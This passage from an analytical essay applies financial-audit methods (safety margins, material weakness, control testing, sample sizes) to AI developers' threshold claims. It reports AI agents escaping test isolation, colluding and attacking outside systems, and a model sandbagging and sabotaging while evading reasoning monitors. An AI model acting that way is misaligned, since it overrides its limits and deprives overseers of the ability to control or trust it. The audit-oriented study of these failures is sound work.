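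Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to setting a working threshold below the real one. Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets alert thresholds below these levels to warn that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. It calls the gap between the two a safety buffer. If capabilities advance faster than expected, Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds.

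Google may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This can be reasonable, because an alert may turn out to be too sensitive, but it could also let a company move a limit that has become inconvenient. An auditor would want evidence for the new threshold that does not depend on the company's wish to release the model.

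The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company removed a sixfold buffer from its testing method in October 2024, because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer it needed. Instead, Anthropic had to argue that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds. The version that took effect in July 2026 contains no numerical buffer.

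Anthropic's reason is a serious objection to fixed margins, because a precise number could suggest knowledge that nobody has. But without a figure, neither the developer nor the auditor can say which errors are too large. Performance materiality is also a judgement, yet financial auditors write down an amount so that they can design tests and others can review the choice. A developer could do the same for each test and revise the figure as the evidence improves.

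### A worked example from a laboratory trial

A trial of novices in a biology laboratory provides figures for testing a safety margin. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) of mid-2025, with the filters that screen for dangerous content (safety classifiers) switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no LLMs. For eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used an adeno-associated virus, which researchers use to carry genes into cells.

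The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The LLM group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but with so few successes the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would finish, far more than did. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the LLM doubled the odds, an auditor relying on this trial alone would see "no significant difference" nearly two times in three. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have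 a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLM help makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit happens to match that of the main measure.

Suppose a developer relies on this estimate to claim that its model stays below a threshold for novice uplift, the factor by which the model raises a novice's chance of success. The thresholds of 2 and 3 times below are illustrative, as are the probabilities in the last column, which come from a rough calculation that assumes the logarithm of the uplift is normally distributed. The same calculation gives an 85% chance that LLMs help at all, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report.

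| Threshold | Factor by which the estimate of 1.42 could be too low | Is the upper limit of 2.62 below the threshold? | Approximate chance that uplift exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | No | 13% |
| 3 times | 2.11 | Yes | 1% |

If the true uplift is 2.5 times, the developer's estimate is wrong by the same amount in both rows. With a threshold of 2 the error is material, because the model has crossed the threshold and the claim is false, but with a threshold of 3 the claim is still true. An auditor who accepted a 5% risk of a wrong opinion, and had no other evidence, could not sign off on the claim in the first case but might in the second.

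An auditor would have to define the threshold before doing this arithmetic. The relevant tier in OpenAI's framework is "meaningful" help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's threshold concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift. If "meaningful" could mean either a twofold or a threefold uplift, nobody can say whether an error that hides a 2.5-fold uplift is material.

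The interval also covers only some sources of error, mainly the small number of participants and the differences between tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk or the effect of additional tools built around a model. Newer models may help more, and the participants had only four hours of training in using LLMs. The trial could also overstate the risk, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which a real attacker could not count on. An auditor should therefore treat the distance from 1.42 to 2.62 as the smallest reasonable margin for this evidence, and add to it for everything the trial left out.

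### Why margins add up badly

An auditor can add up errors in accounts because they are amounts of money, but gains in what a model can do may multiply. The Code lists several ways to draw out a model's full ability, including better prompts, tools such as web search, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan its work and retry after a failure. Suppose a developer's tests missed the gains from three such methods, each of which would make a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed. Adding the three 50% increases would make the novice 2.5 times as likely to succeed, but if the gains multiply, the figure is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times.

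An auditor who divides a safety margin among several sources of error, as financial auditors divide materiality among accounts, needs to account for errors that multiply. In the trial example, the estimate of 1.42 could rise by a factor of 2.11, or 111%, before it reached a threshold of 3. Dividing that 111% equally among three sources of error would allow each to raise the estimate by 37%. But three gains of 37% multiply to a factor of 2.57, which would put the uplift at about 3.7 times, over the threshold. The correct factor for each source is the cube root of 2.11, or about 1.28, which allows a gain of 28%. Auditors who prefer to add can add the logarithms of these factors instead of multiplying them.

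Multiplying the gains assumes that they neither overlap nor reinforce each other. They may overlap if, for example, a better prompt and better scaffolding both make a model check its work. They may also reinforce each other, since a tool may be useless until scaffolding lets the model call it. Only testing the combination can settle this, and an attacker may find a combination that no evaluator has tried. OpenAI acknowledges the problem by treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

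Multiples also have a ceiling, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In the trial, 55.3% of the internet group completed the cell culture task, so even the most capable model could have raised that rate by a factor of at most about 1.8, which is below a threshold of 2. Developers need to set multiples for tasks that novices rarely complete alone, or use absolute success rates instead.

Errors in model evaluations also seldom cancel out, as errors in accounts can. A company may overstate one customer's debt and understate another's, leaving the total nearly right. But missed prompts, tools and scaffolding nearly always make a model look weaker than it is, so an auditor can't assume that many small omissions will average out.

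The risk of error also accumulates across claims. A developer's report may contain separate claims about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, for several versions of a model and several safeguards. If a report contains 20 independent claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). To keep that chance at 5%, the auditor would have to reduce the risk for each claim to about 0.26%.

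The claims are unlikely to be independent, because the same staff may have tested them with the same methods. If they were perfectly correlated, so that all were right or all were wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong would fall from 64% to 5%. But a single mistaken assumption about elicitation would then make every claim false. An auditor therefore needs to say whether a stated risk of 5% applies to each claim or to the whole report, and which claims rest on the same evidence.

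### How long a margin lasts

A margin that is wide enough on the day of the test may be too thin a few months later. Google DeepMind designed the buffer in its first framework (2024) to cover the gap between rounds of evaluation. Such a buffer has to be wider if capabilities grow faster or the gap lasts longer.

The best-known measure of growth in AI capability is the task horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A later paper from the UK AI Security Institute, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), gives a slower doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete with 80% success. If a quantity doubles every D months, a safety margin of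 factor k lasts D × log₂(k) months.

| Margin | Lasts, if capability doubles every 4 months | Lasts, if capability doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 2 times | 4 months | 2.9 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 5.9 months |
| 8 times | 12 months | 8.8 months |

Horizons grow eightfold between yearly audits if they double every four months, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days. If the hazard grew as fast as the horizon, a developer relying on a yearly audit would therefore need a safety margin of 8 to 17 times on the day of the test.

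There is no good reason to think that biological hazard grows at the same rate as a model's task horizon. The horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, mostly in software, and a model with twice the horizon does not necessarily give a novice twice as much help with a weapon. Hong and colleagues point out that leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet in the novice trial, access to the models did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks. Hazard could also grow faster than the horizon for a time. Models in the trial often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and a model that stopped making that mistake might suddenly remove a large obstacle. The horizon's doubling time is a reason to doubt that a yearly audit is frequent enough, but an auditor cannot use it to calculate the margin that a biological claim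 needs.

The trend also describes successive models rather than a single model. After release, an unchanged model loses margin only as people find better ways to use it or get around its safeguards. The developer's next model may have no margin left on the day it is released.

The reporting rules partly account for safety margins shrinking as models improve. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. If task horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.8 in six. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its safety justification must finish a new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds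 the highest risk tier they have already reached, and an auditor could compare that forecast with the margin. If a developer expects to reach the next tier in five months, an assurance that users will rely on for a year covers too long a period.

Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, while outside reviewers check its compliance with the policy's procedures roughly once a year. A yearly cycle is easier to defend for procedures, which change more slowly than models. For a threshold claim, an auditor could limit the opinion to a named version of the model and list the events after which the opinion would no longer apply. Signatories to the Code already have to give the AI Office much of that list, because they must report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

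## Inherent risk and control risk at an AI developer

A safety margin determines how large an error in a threshold claim can be before it matters. The more likely such an error is, before and after the developer's controls, the harder the auditor has to look for it. Financial auditors call these two likelihoods inherent risk and control risk. Some developers now publish results that seem suited to assessing both, because they describe what a model can do with its safeguards off and on.

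### One model in two forms

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release explains that the two have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers that watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a cyber classifier triggers, an earlier model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards from Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. On tests of skills such as exploiting software flaws, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

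An auditor would naturally treat what Mythos 5 can do as the inherent risk, and the chance that Anthropic's controls fail to keep that ability from a malicious user as the control risk. Classifiers may miss a dangerous request. Security may fail, and because the restricted and unrestricted forms of the model share weights, a thief who copied the weights would have the model without its classifiers. Managers may decide to give the unrestricted form to a partner who misuses it. Incident response may fail if nobody notices the misuse in time to stop it.

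Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which their *System Card* (2026) describes as one model with different levels of safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under one name but planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers at first. Astra is OpenAI's first model at its "Critical" level, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

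An auditor has to know whether a claim concerns the model before or after its controls. In the model card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from releasing the model remained low "given our current mitigations". A single failed control could make this claim false. For Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with making novel chemical or biological weapons. That claim is about the model's own ability, so it would be false if the model had crossed the threshold, even with every classifier working perfectly. Anthropic chooses which form of the model to test depending on the context and labels the results. An auditor should check those labels, because a low score for Fable 5 is not evidence about Mythos 5.

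### A dangerous model and a false claim

The mapping confuses the risk of harm with inherent risk, which in an audit is the risk that a claim is false. For example, OpenAI states that Astra has reached the Critical level. The hazard is large, but the inherent risk of this statement is low, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its model is, and readers would lose little if it did.

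Anthropic's CB-2 judgement has much higher inherent risk. Anthropic called it a "much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The chance of a false claim is greatest for models close to a threshold. A more dangerous model that the developer has already placed above the threshold could be easier to audit.

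Controls differ in the same way. Some prevent harm, and others prevent a developer from publishing something false:

| | Risk of harm | Risk of a false threshold claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before controls | The model can help with a weapon | The true result is near the threshold and hard to measure |
| Controls | Classifiers, security, limits on access, incident response | Test protocols, independent review of results, checks on the published report |
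| Controls fail | An attacker gets the help | Readers rely on a wrong claim that nobody corrects |

Anthropic's June card had a small reporting error. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by the model as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the detailed assessment, and corrected the summary 16 days after publication. The error was probably harmless because it made the model look slightly more dangerous than Anthropic believed, but preventing it would have taken a proofreader rather than a classifier.

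The two columns overlap when a developer claims that its model stays below a threshold with safeguards in place. The safeguards are then part of the claim, so a broken classifier can both let an attacker through and make the claim false. The auditor therefore has to test the safeguards as well as the controls over reporting.

A truthful report of a grave hazard can earn a clean opinion, so a critic could object that an audit of claims is too narrow. The report would still give a regulator or the developer's board the information to act. Regulators can also have auditors assess compliance with safety duties, as the EU does for large online platforms. But an auditor asked only about a claim should not let a clean opinion suggest that the model is safe.

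### Unlikely but very large errors

Auditors rate inherent risk on a "spectrum" from lower to higher. Under the Professional Regulatory Board of Accountancy's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2019)* (2020), which reproduces the international standard ISA 315, a risk's place depends on the combination of how likely a misstatement is and how large it would be. Cash in a supermarket's tills is likely to be misstated because people steal it, but the amounts are too small to put it near the top. If a company is negotiating to sell part of its business, the value it assigns to that part may be both likely to be wrong and large, so it could rank much higher.

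A misstatement can also rank high if it is less likely but would be very large. Under ISA 315, a risk close to the upper end is a "significant risk". The auditor must then evaluate whether the controls over it are well designed and in use, direct some tests specifically at it, and tell the company's board about it. An auditor who wants to rely on those controls must test them in the current year, even if they worked well the year before.

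In ISA 315, the factors that raise inherent risk are complexity, subjectivity, change, uncertainty and susceptibility to bias. A threshold claim about a new model can rate high on all five. The tests are complicated, people disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help, models change within months, nobody knows what the tests missed, and the developer profits from a low result. An auditor would have good reason to treat the claim as a significant risk without estimating the probability of an attack.

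The spectrum has a lower limit, however. According to the IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019) First-Time Implementation Guide* (2022), written by staff of the board that issues the ISAs, a risk of material misstatement exists only where there is a "reasonable possibility" that a misstatement will occur and that it would be material. An error too unlikely to meet this test falls outside the spectrum, however large it would be.

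Whether a catastrophic hazard counts as a reasonable possibility depends on whether the auditor is assessing the chance of an attack or the chance that a claim about the hazard is false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a threshold claim is false, and a one in 1,000 chance that a false claim leads to an attack. The chance of an attack by this route is one in 5,000, which an auditor might dismiss as remote. But the 20% chance that the claim is false is clearly a reasonable possibility. An auditor who confused the two risks would leave the most important claim out of the audit.

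The lower limit could still exclude claims that deserve attention. If a developer says that a model is harmless and the claim has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a financial auditor would probably not examine it further. An auditor concerned with mass casualties might want to, and would then need a limit below the one in the ISAs for the largest hazards.

Likelihood is hard to judge for a capability that no earlier model had. Financial auditors know which accounts have often been wrong and can look at errors from earlier years. No such record exists for a claim about Astra's Critical capabilities, since OpenAI had assessed its previous models at the lower level, "High". Under ISA 315, auditors can avoid false precision by making a judgement within a range instead of giving a percentage, but without experience that judgement may be little better than a guess.

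When nobody can estimate inherent risk, an auditor could set it at the maximum, as the American profession did with SAS 39. This is sensible for a first claim about a new capability, but if auditors did it for every claim, the spectrum of inherent risk would no longer help them decide where to spend their time. They could reserve the maximum for new capabilities and for results near a threshold, and give a lower rating to a small model with far weaker results. They would also have to revise the rating when new evidence contradicted it, as ISA 315 already requires.

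### Material weakness

Auditors of many US listed companies give an opinion on the controls that keep the accounts reliable, as well as on the accounts themselves. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the opinion on controls depends on whether there is a "material weakness", which is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected in time.

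Suppose a clerk can add a supplier to a company's records and pay it millions of dollars without anyone else's approval. Even if the clerk has never stolen anything and the accounts are correct, the auditor can find a material weakness, because the severity of a weakness depends on what could happen, not on whether it has happened. A company with one material weakness cannot have effective controls, so the auditor has to give an adverse opinion on them, even if the opinion on the accounts is clean.

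By the same reasoning, an auditor could criticise a developer for letting one engineer switch off the biological classifiers for a customer without a second person's approval, before any customer had built a weapon. The developer could not defend the arrangement by pointing to its clean record. Similarly, under the PCAOB's standards for financial audits, an auditor who finds no misstatements cannot conclude from this that a control works, and has to test the control directly.

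Other features of the standard suit rare hazards. Auditors can decide that a misstatement is reasonably possible without giving a percentage. They must also consider deficiencies together, so a slow alert system and an understaffed response team might amount to a material weakness even if neither would alone. They treat some findings as signs of a material weakness regardless of the sums involved, such as fraud by senior managers or an audit committee's failure to oversee the reporting. At an AI developer, an executive concealing even a minor test result could be a comparable sign.

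The PCAOB defines a material weakness as a deficiency in controls that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected in time. It takes "reasonable possibility" from an accounting standard that excludes remote events. If an auditor replaced "material misstatement" with "catastrophe", a developer could argue that attackers capable of using its model to cause one are so rare that no weakness in its controls makes a catastrophe reasonably possible. The definition avoids this objection only if the auditor asks about the failure that controls are supposed to prevent, such as someone getting dangerous help or a false claim reaching the public.

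Effective controls can also fail sometimes. The PCAOB accepts this, which is reasonable if each error costs a few thousand dollars. A classifier that stopped all but one in 10,000 dangerous requests (an illustrative rate) might look effective by this standard, yet one successful request could be enough for an attack. Unlike the harm from a catastrophe, the possible error in many accounts is also limited, because a company with a recorded balance of $1 million generally cannot have overstated it by more than $1 million.

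Management and the auditor must measure controls against the same recognised framework. The PCAOB's example comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, not from an audited company. AI developers, however, write their own safety frameworks. A developer could therefore pass an audit while requiring only one approval to switch off classifiers, if its own framework asked for no more.

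Material weakness is the closest concept in financial auditing, because auditors can apply it to an event that has never occurred. Using it for frontier AI would require independent criteria and a stricter view of single failures. One possible rule is to treat a deficiency as material if it leaves only one control against a catastrophic hazard. The PCAOB allows a second control to compensate for a weak one only if the second is precise enough to catch a material error. An auditor could apply the same condition to a classifier or a monitor.

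### Whether controls work in practice

Auditors have to test controls for two kinds of deficiency, which the PCAOB calls deficiencies in design and deficiencies in operation. A control is deficient in design if it would not achieve its purpose even if it worked as intended. It is deficient in operation if it is well designed but does not work as intended, or if the person in charge of it lacks the authority or competence to use it.

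| Control at a developer | Question about design | Question about operation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Would it catch dangerous requests if it ran as specified? | Did it run for every customer and product? |
| Isolation of test systems | Would the restrictions keep an agent inside? | Were they in force on every run? |
| Release decision | Can the people deciding refuse, and do they get the evidence first? | Did they see it before each release? |
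| Incident response | Does someone have the power to stop a model? | How long did it take to stop one last time? |

An auditor needs more than policies and assurances to judge how a control operates. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually provide. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, reading records and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. Performing the control again would mean sending a classifier requests it should block, or staging a drill to test incident response.

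This requires access that developers may hesitate to give. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that auditors can assess only the design of controls if they lack interviews, incident records and similar evidence. Testing technical controls also requires material such as logs, evaluation results or, in some cases, the model weights, and a leak of the weights could enable a catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues propose giving auditors access in secure rooms, with time limits and monitored sessions. If a developer refuses access even on these terms, they argue that the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

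Release decisions are unusually easy to test because they are so rare. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, or a little over three releases a year. A financial auditor usually has to sample from thousands of approved payments, but an auditor of a developer could examine every release decision. For each one, the auditor could check which model version the evaluators tested, whether the results were available before the decision, who objected, and whether the developer changed a threshold during the process. Comparing the results with the thresholds again would show whether the evidence supported the decision.

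Examining every past release decision removes sampling risk for those decisions, but four sound decisions are weak evidence that the fifth will be sound. If a developer's process went wrong one time in five, it would still produce four sound decisions about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The auditor also needs to find releases that never went through the process, for example by comparing the list of decisions with the records of which models staff and customers could use. A developer may also expose people to a model without calling it a release, such as by letting staff use it internally or by adding an old model to a new product.

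### Controls that change between audits

A clean opinion on a company's controls applies to a particular date. The auditor has to warn readers that controls may become inadequate later as conditions change or as staff follow them less carefully. The PCAOB requires a new control to have worked long enough for the auditor to test it. An auditor who relied on the control it replaced earlier in the year also has to test that one.

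AI developers may change a control before an auditor could finish an audit. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic updated the model's card because it had changed a safeguard that limits help with developing rival AI models. The safeguard now passes requests to an Opus model. OpenAI (2026) added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to Astra's system card 26 days after the model's release. An audit that found every safeguard working on the release date would be weak evidence about agents that keep working for days without a person watching.

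Financial auditors may test a fully automated control once and conclude that it still works if the program has not changed since and the company controls software changes well. A classifier is also automated, but it may become less effective even if its code stays the same, because people keep looking for ways around it. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models and classifiers to become outdated faster than findings about security systems or governance.

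A new model can also weaken an existing control. OpenAI monitors the reasoning its models write before they answer, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. In tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra avoided detection when it deliberately did badly on an evaluation, and sometimes when it carried out sabotage tasks. The overview also reports improvements, including roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But these flags are less reliable if the model can hide its reasoning. Such a model can also hide its abilities in the tests that auditors use to judge inherent risk, so inherent risk and control risk may rise together.

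A company that says it has fixed a material weakness can ask its auditor to check before the next yearly audit. The PCAOB's *AS 6115* covers this voluntary engagement, in which the auditor obtains reasonable assurance about whether the weakness still exists on a specified date. AI developers could use the same approach after an incident, when customers and regulators have most reason to doubt a developer's claim that the problem is fixed.

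### The containment incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached systems outside the laboratory that was testing or training them. These incidents provide evidence about how well developers' controls work.

The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts date the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation would score them.

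At least two controls failed. Isolation should have kept the agents apart and inside the test, and monitoring should have alerted OpenAI when isolation failed. The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, nine days after the attack had begun. A financial auditor who discovers a material error that the company's controls would have missed treats it as an indicator of a material weakness. An error that a customer or victim discovers first should count at least as heavily.

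Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. On July 30, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that it had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest evaluation took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. The misconfiguration suggests a deficiency in operation, since staff set up the tests wrongly. But if one wrong setting was enough to let a model reach a real organisation, the design was also deficient, because no second control caught the mistake. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

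OpenAI strengthened its controls before releasing Astra on September 3. The OpenAI overview lists stricter isolation, monitoring of everything its models do in internal use, and an evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 had said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Isolation failed again, but incident response was apparently faster. OpenAI reported this event within five days, whereas it took nine to recognise its part in the July attack.

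The incidents can be relevant to a claim about a released model because a developer's staff, test systems and monitoring serve many models. OpenAI noted that Astra had played no part in exploiting Hugging Face, and none of the incidents shows that a classifier failed to stop a member of the public. But an auditor of a claim about Astra would still need to know whether the isolation that failed in July also protected Astra's tests and weights. If it did, the auditor should assess control risk at the maximum until tests of the new controls justify a lower figure. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is ineffective than to conclude that it is effective.

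The incidents also reveal a gap in the threshold claim. A developer could truthfully say that its released model is below a threshold while an unreleased one attacks outside systems during testing. To cover this hazard, the claim would have to include models that only the developer's staff use. An auditor also cannot calculate a failure rate from the known incidents, because some escapes may have gone undetected and nobody has published how many test runs took place without one.

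### Internal audit at developers

Most large companies have internal auditors, who are employees or contractors that check the company's controls and report to its board, so that the managers they criticise cannot easily suppress their findings. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at frontier developers went beyond particular technical claims and security certificates to cover the whole organisation. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about their risk management. An internal audit department would be an obvious way to meet this commitment, but it is not required.

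Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which internal auditors could work. They could check a model's abilities and classifiers, the systems around it such as access controls and monitoring, or the governance that decides on releases. They consider checks of the model the most direct, but the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date. Audits of governance are cheap and stay current for longer, but a company with excellent committees may still have controls that don't work. Their example is Equifax, the credit agency, which had written risk policies but did not patch known flaws before its 2017 data breach.

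The July attack fits the middle level. Auditors of systems check whether logs capture what happens, monitoring produces useful alerts and staff can contain a problem. If internal auditors had tested these controls on a running evaluation at the right time, they might have found 70,000 messages between agents that were not supposed to communicate. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance, more frequent ones for the riskiest areas, automated checks where possible, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Even a rapid review would have started too late to stop an attack that lasted three days, so internal auditors would mainly help by finding weak monitoring before an incident.

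Independence is the main difficulty. Employees of a developer have the easiest access to secret material, but outsiders may see their reports as the company assessing itself. Contractors look more independent, but they need access to sensitive systems and may be reluctant to criticise a client that buys other services from them. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. Their paper compares designs and does not study internal audit departments at AI developers, so it provides no evidence that this arrangement finds more failures than the alternatives.

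External auditors may use internal auditors' work to reduce their own, after assessing how competent and objective the internal auditors are. The PCAOB forbids them to use work from people with low objectivity, however competent, and requires them to do more of the work themselves as the risk associated with a control increases. An external auditor would therefore have to repeat the most important tests of a classifier or an isolation system that guards against mass casualties.

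## Sampling for rare failures

When inherent risk and control risk are high, an auditor usually has to test more items, and financial auditors use sampling formulas to decide how many. An auditor of a threshold claim would send test requests to a model instead of checking invoices, and could use the same formulas if a sample can catch the failures that matter.

### Sample sizes

Monetary unit sampling is a common way to test an account balance. The auditor treats each dollar in the balance as an item, draws dollars at equal intervals, and examines the invoice that each one belongs to. A $50,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to enter the sample as a $5,000 one. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing a misstatement and expects to find no errors, the sample size is

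n = 3 × BV ÷ TM

where BV is the book value of the account and TM the tolerable misstatement. The 3 is a rounded value of −ln(0.05), or 2.996.

Suppose customers owe the manufacturer from the earlier example $60 million on 5,000 invoices. With a tolerable misstatement of $1 million, the auditor samples 180 of those dollars and examines at most 180 invoices. With $100,000, the sample grows to 1,800. With $10,000, it would be 18,000, more than the number of invoices, so the auditor would examine them all. At a tolerable misstatement of zero, the formula divides by zero and no finite sample is large enough. The auditor can still check every invoice, but nobody can check every request that users will ever send to a model.

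Many tests of a model have only two outcomes, pass or fail. If a model gives dangerous help in response to a fraction p of some type of request, the chance that n randomly chosen requests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the size of a zero-failure sample:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure, 5% risk | Tests without a failure, 1% risk |
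|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Cutting the risk of a wrong conclusion from 5% to 1% increases the sample size by only about half, but ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Accepting a higher risk does not shrink the sample much. With the 12.5% detection risk from the audit risk model example, ruling out a 1% failure rate would still take 207 tests.

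These sample sizes assume that no test fails. If one of 299 requests produces dangerous help, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. A financial auditor could extend the sample to see whether the error was isolated, but for a catastrophic hazard, one dangerous answer may already make the threshold claim false.

The formula also shows how much testing a developer would need if it could not accept a single failure. Suppose users will send a model a billion requests over its lifetime, and the auditor wants to be 95% sure that the chance of any failure in that lifetime is below 5%. If the auditor treats each lifetime as one item, the table gives 59 lifetimes without a failure, so the developer would need to run 59 billion test requests without a failure.

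### Four reasons to doubt sampling

A critic could therefore argue, for four reasons, that auditors cannot sample for the errors that matter in a catastrophic hazard. Dangerous failures are too rare for a sample to contain one. Attackers choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random. Nobody can list a model's future uses, so there is no population to sample from. And nobody can let a catastrophe happen in a test. An auditor needs to consider each reason separately because they don't all apply to the same claims.

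Engineers encountered the problem of rare failures long ago, in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show that flight software had a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once every 10 billion hours. A single copy would need to run for about 1.1 million years before testers could expect one failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years.

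Fixing each fault and extrapolating from the improvement did not help much. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. A system with one input a month and a test time of a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. Language models receive inputs far more often, but developers can run many copies at once. A company that serves millions of users can run three million test requests, so rarity alone does not stop an auditor from ruling out a failure rate of one in a million per request. But a person or a program still has to grade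 all three million answers. If the grader misses half of the dangerous ones, the sample has to be twice as large. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people have to review about 300 false alarms.

A developer that tests its safeguards separately needs smaller samples, but it must then make an assumption about how often the safeguards fail together. Suppose the model refuses all but one in 1,000 dangerous requests, and a classifier misses one in 1,000. About 3,000 tests of each could support these rates, and if the two fail independently, together they would let through one request in a million. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming independence. If two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that they fail together once in 10 billion hours. The true joint rate could be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not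 reveal the difference.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, the paper explains, is that some inputs are difficult for every version. Similarly, a request in an obscure language might get past both a model's refusal training and its classifier.

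### What prior evidence adds

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer can conclude from a test without failures. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that software which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

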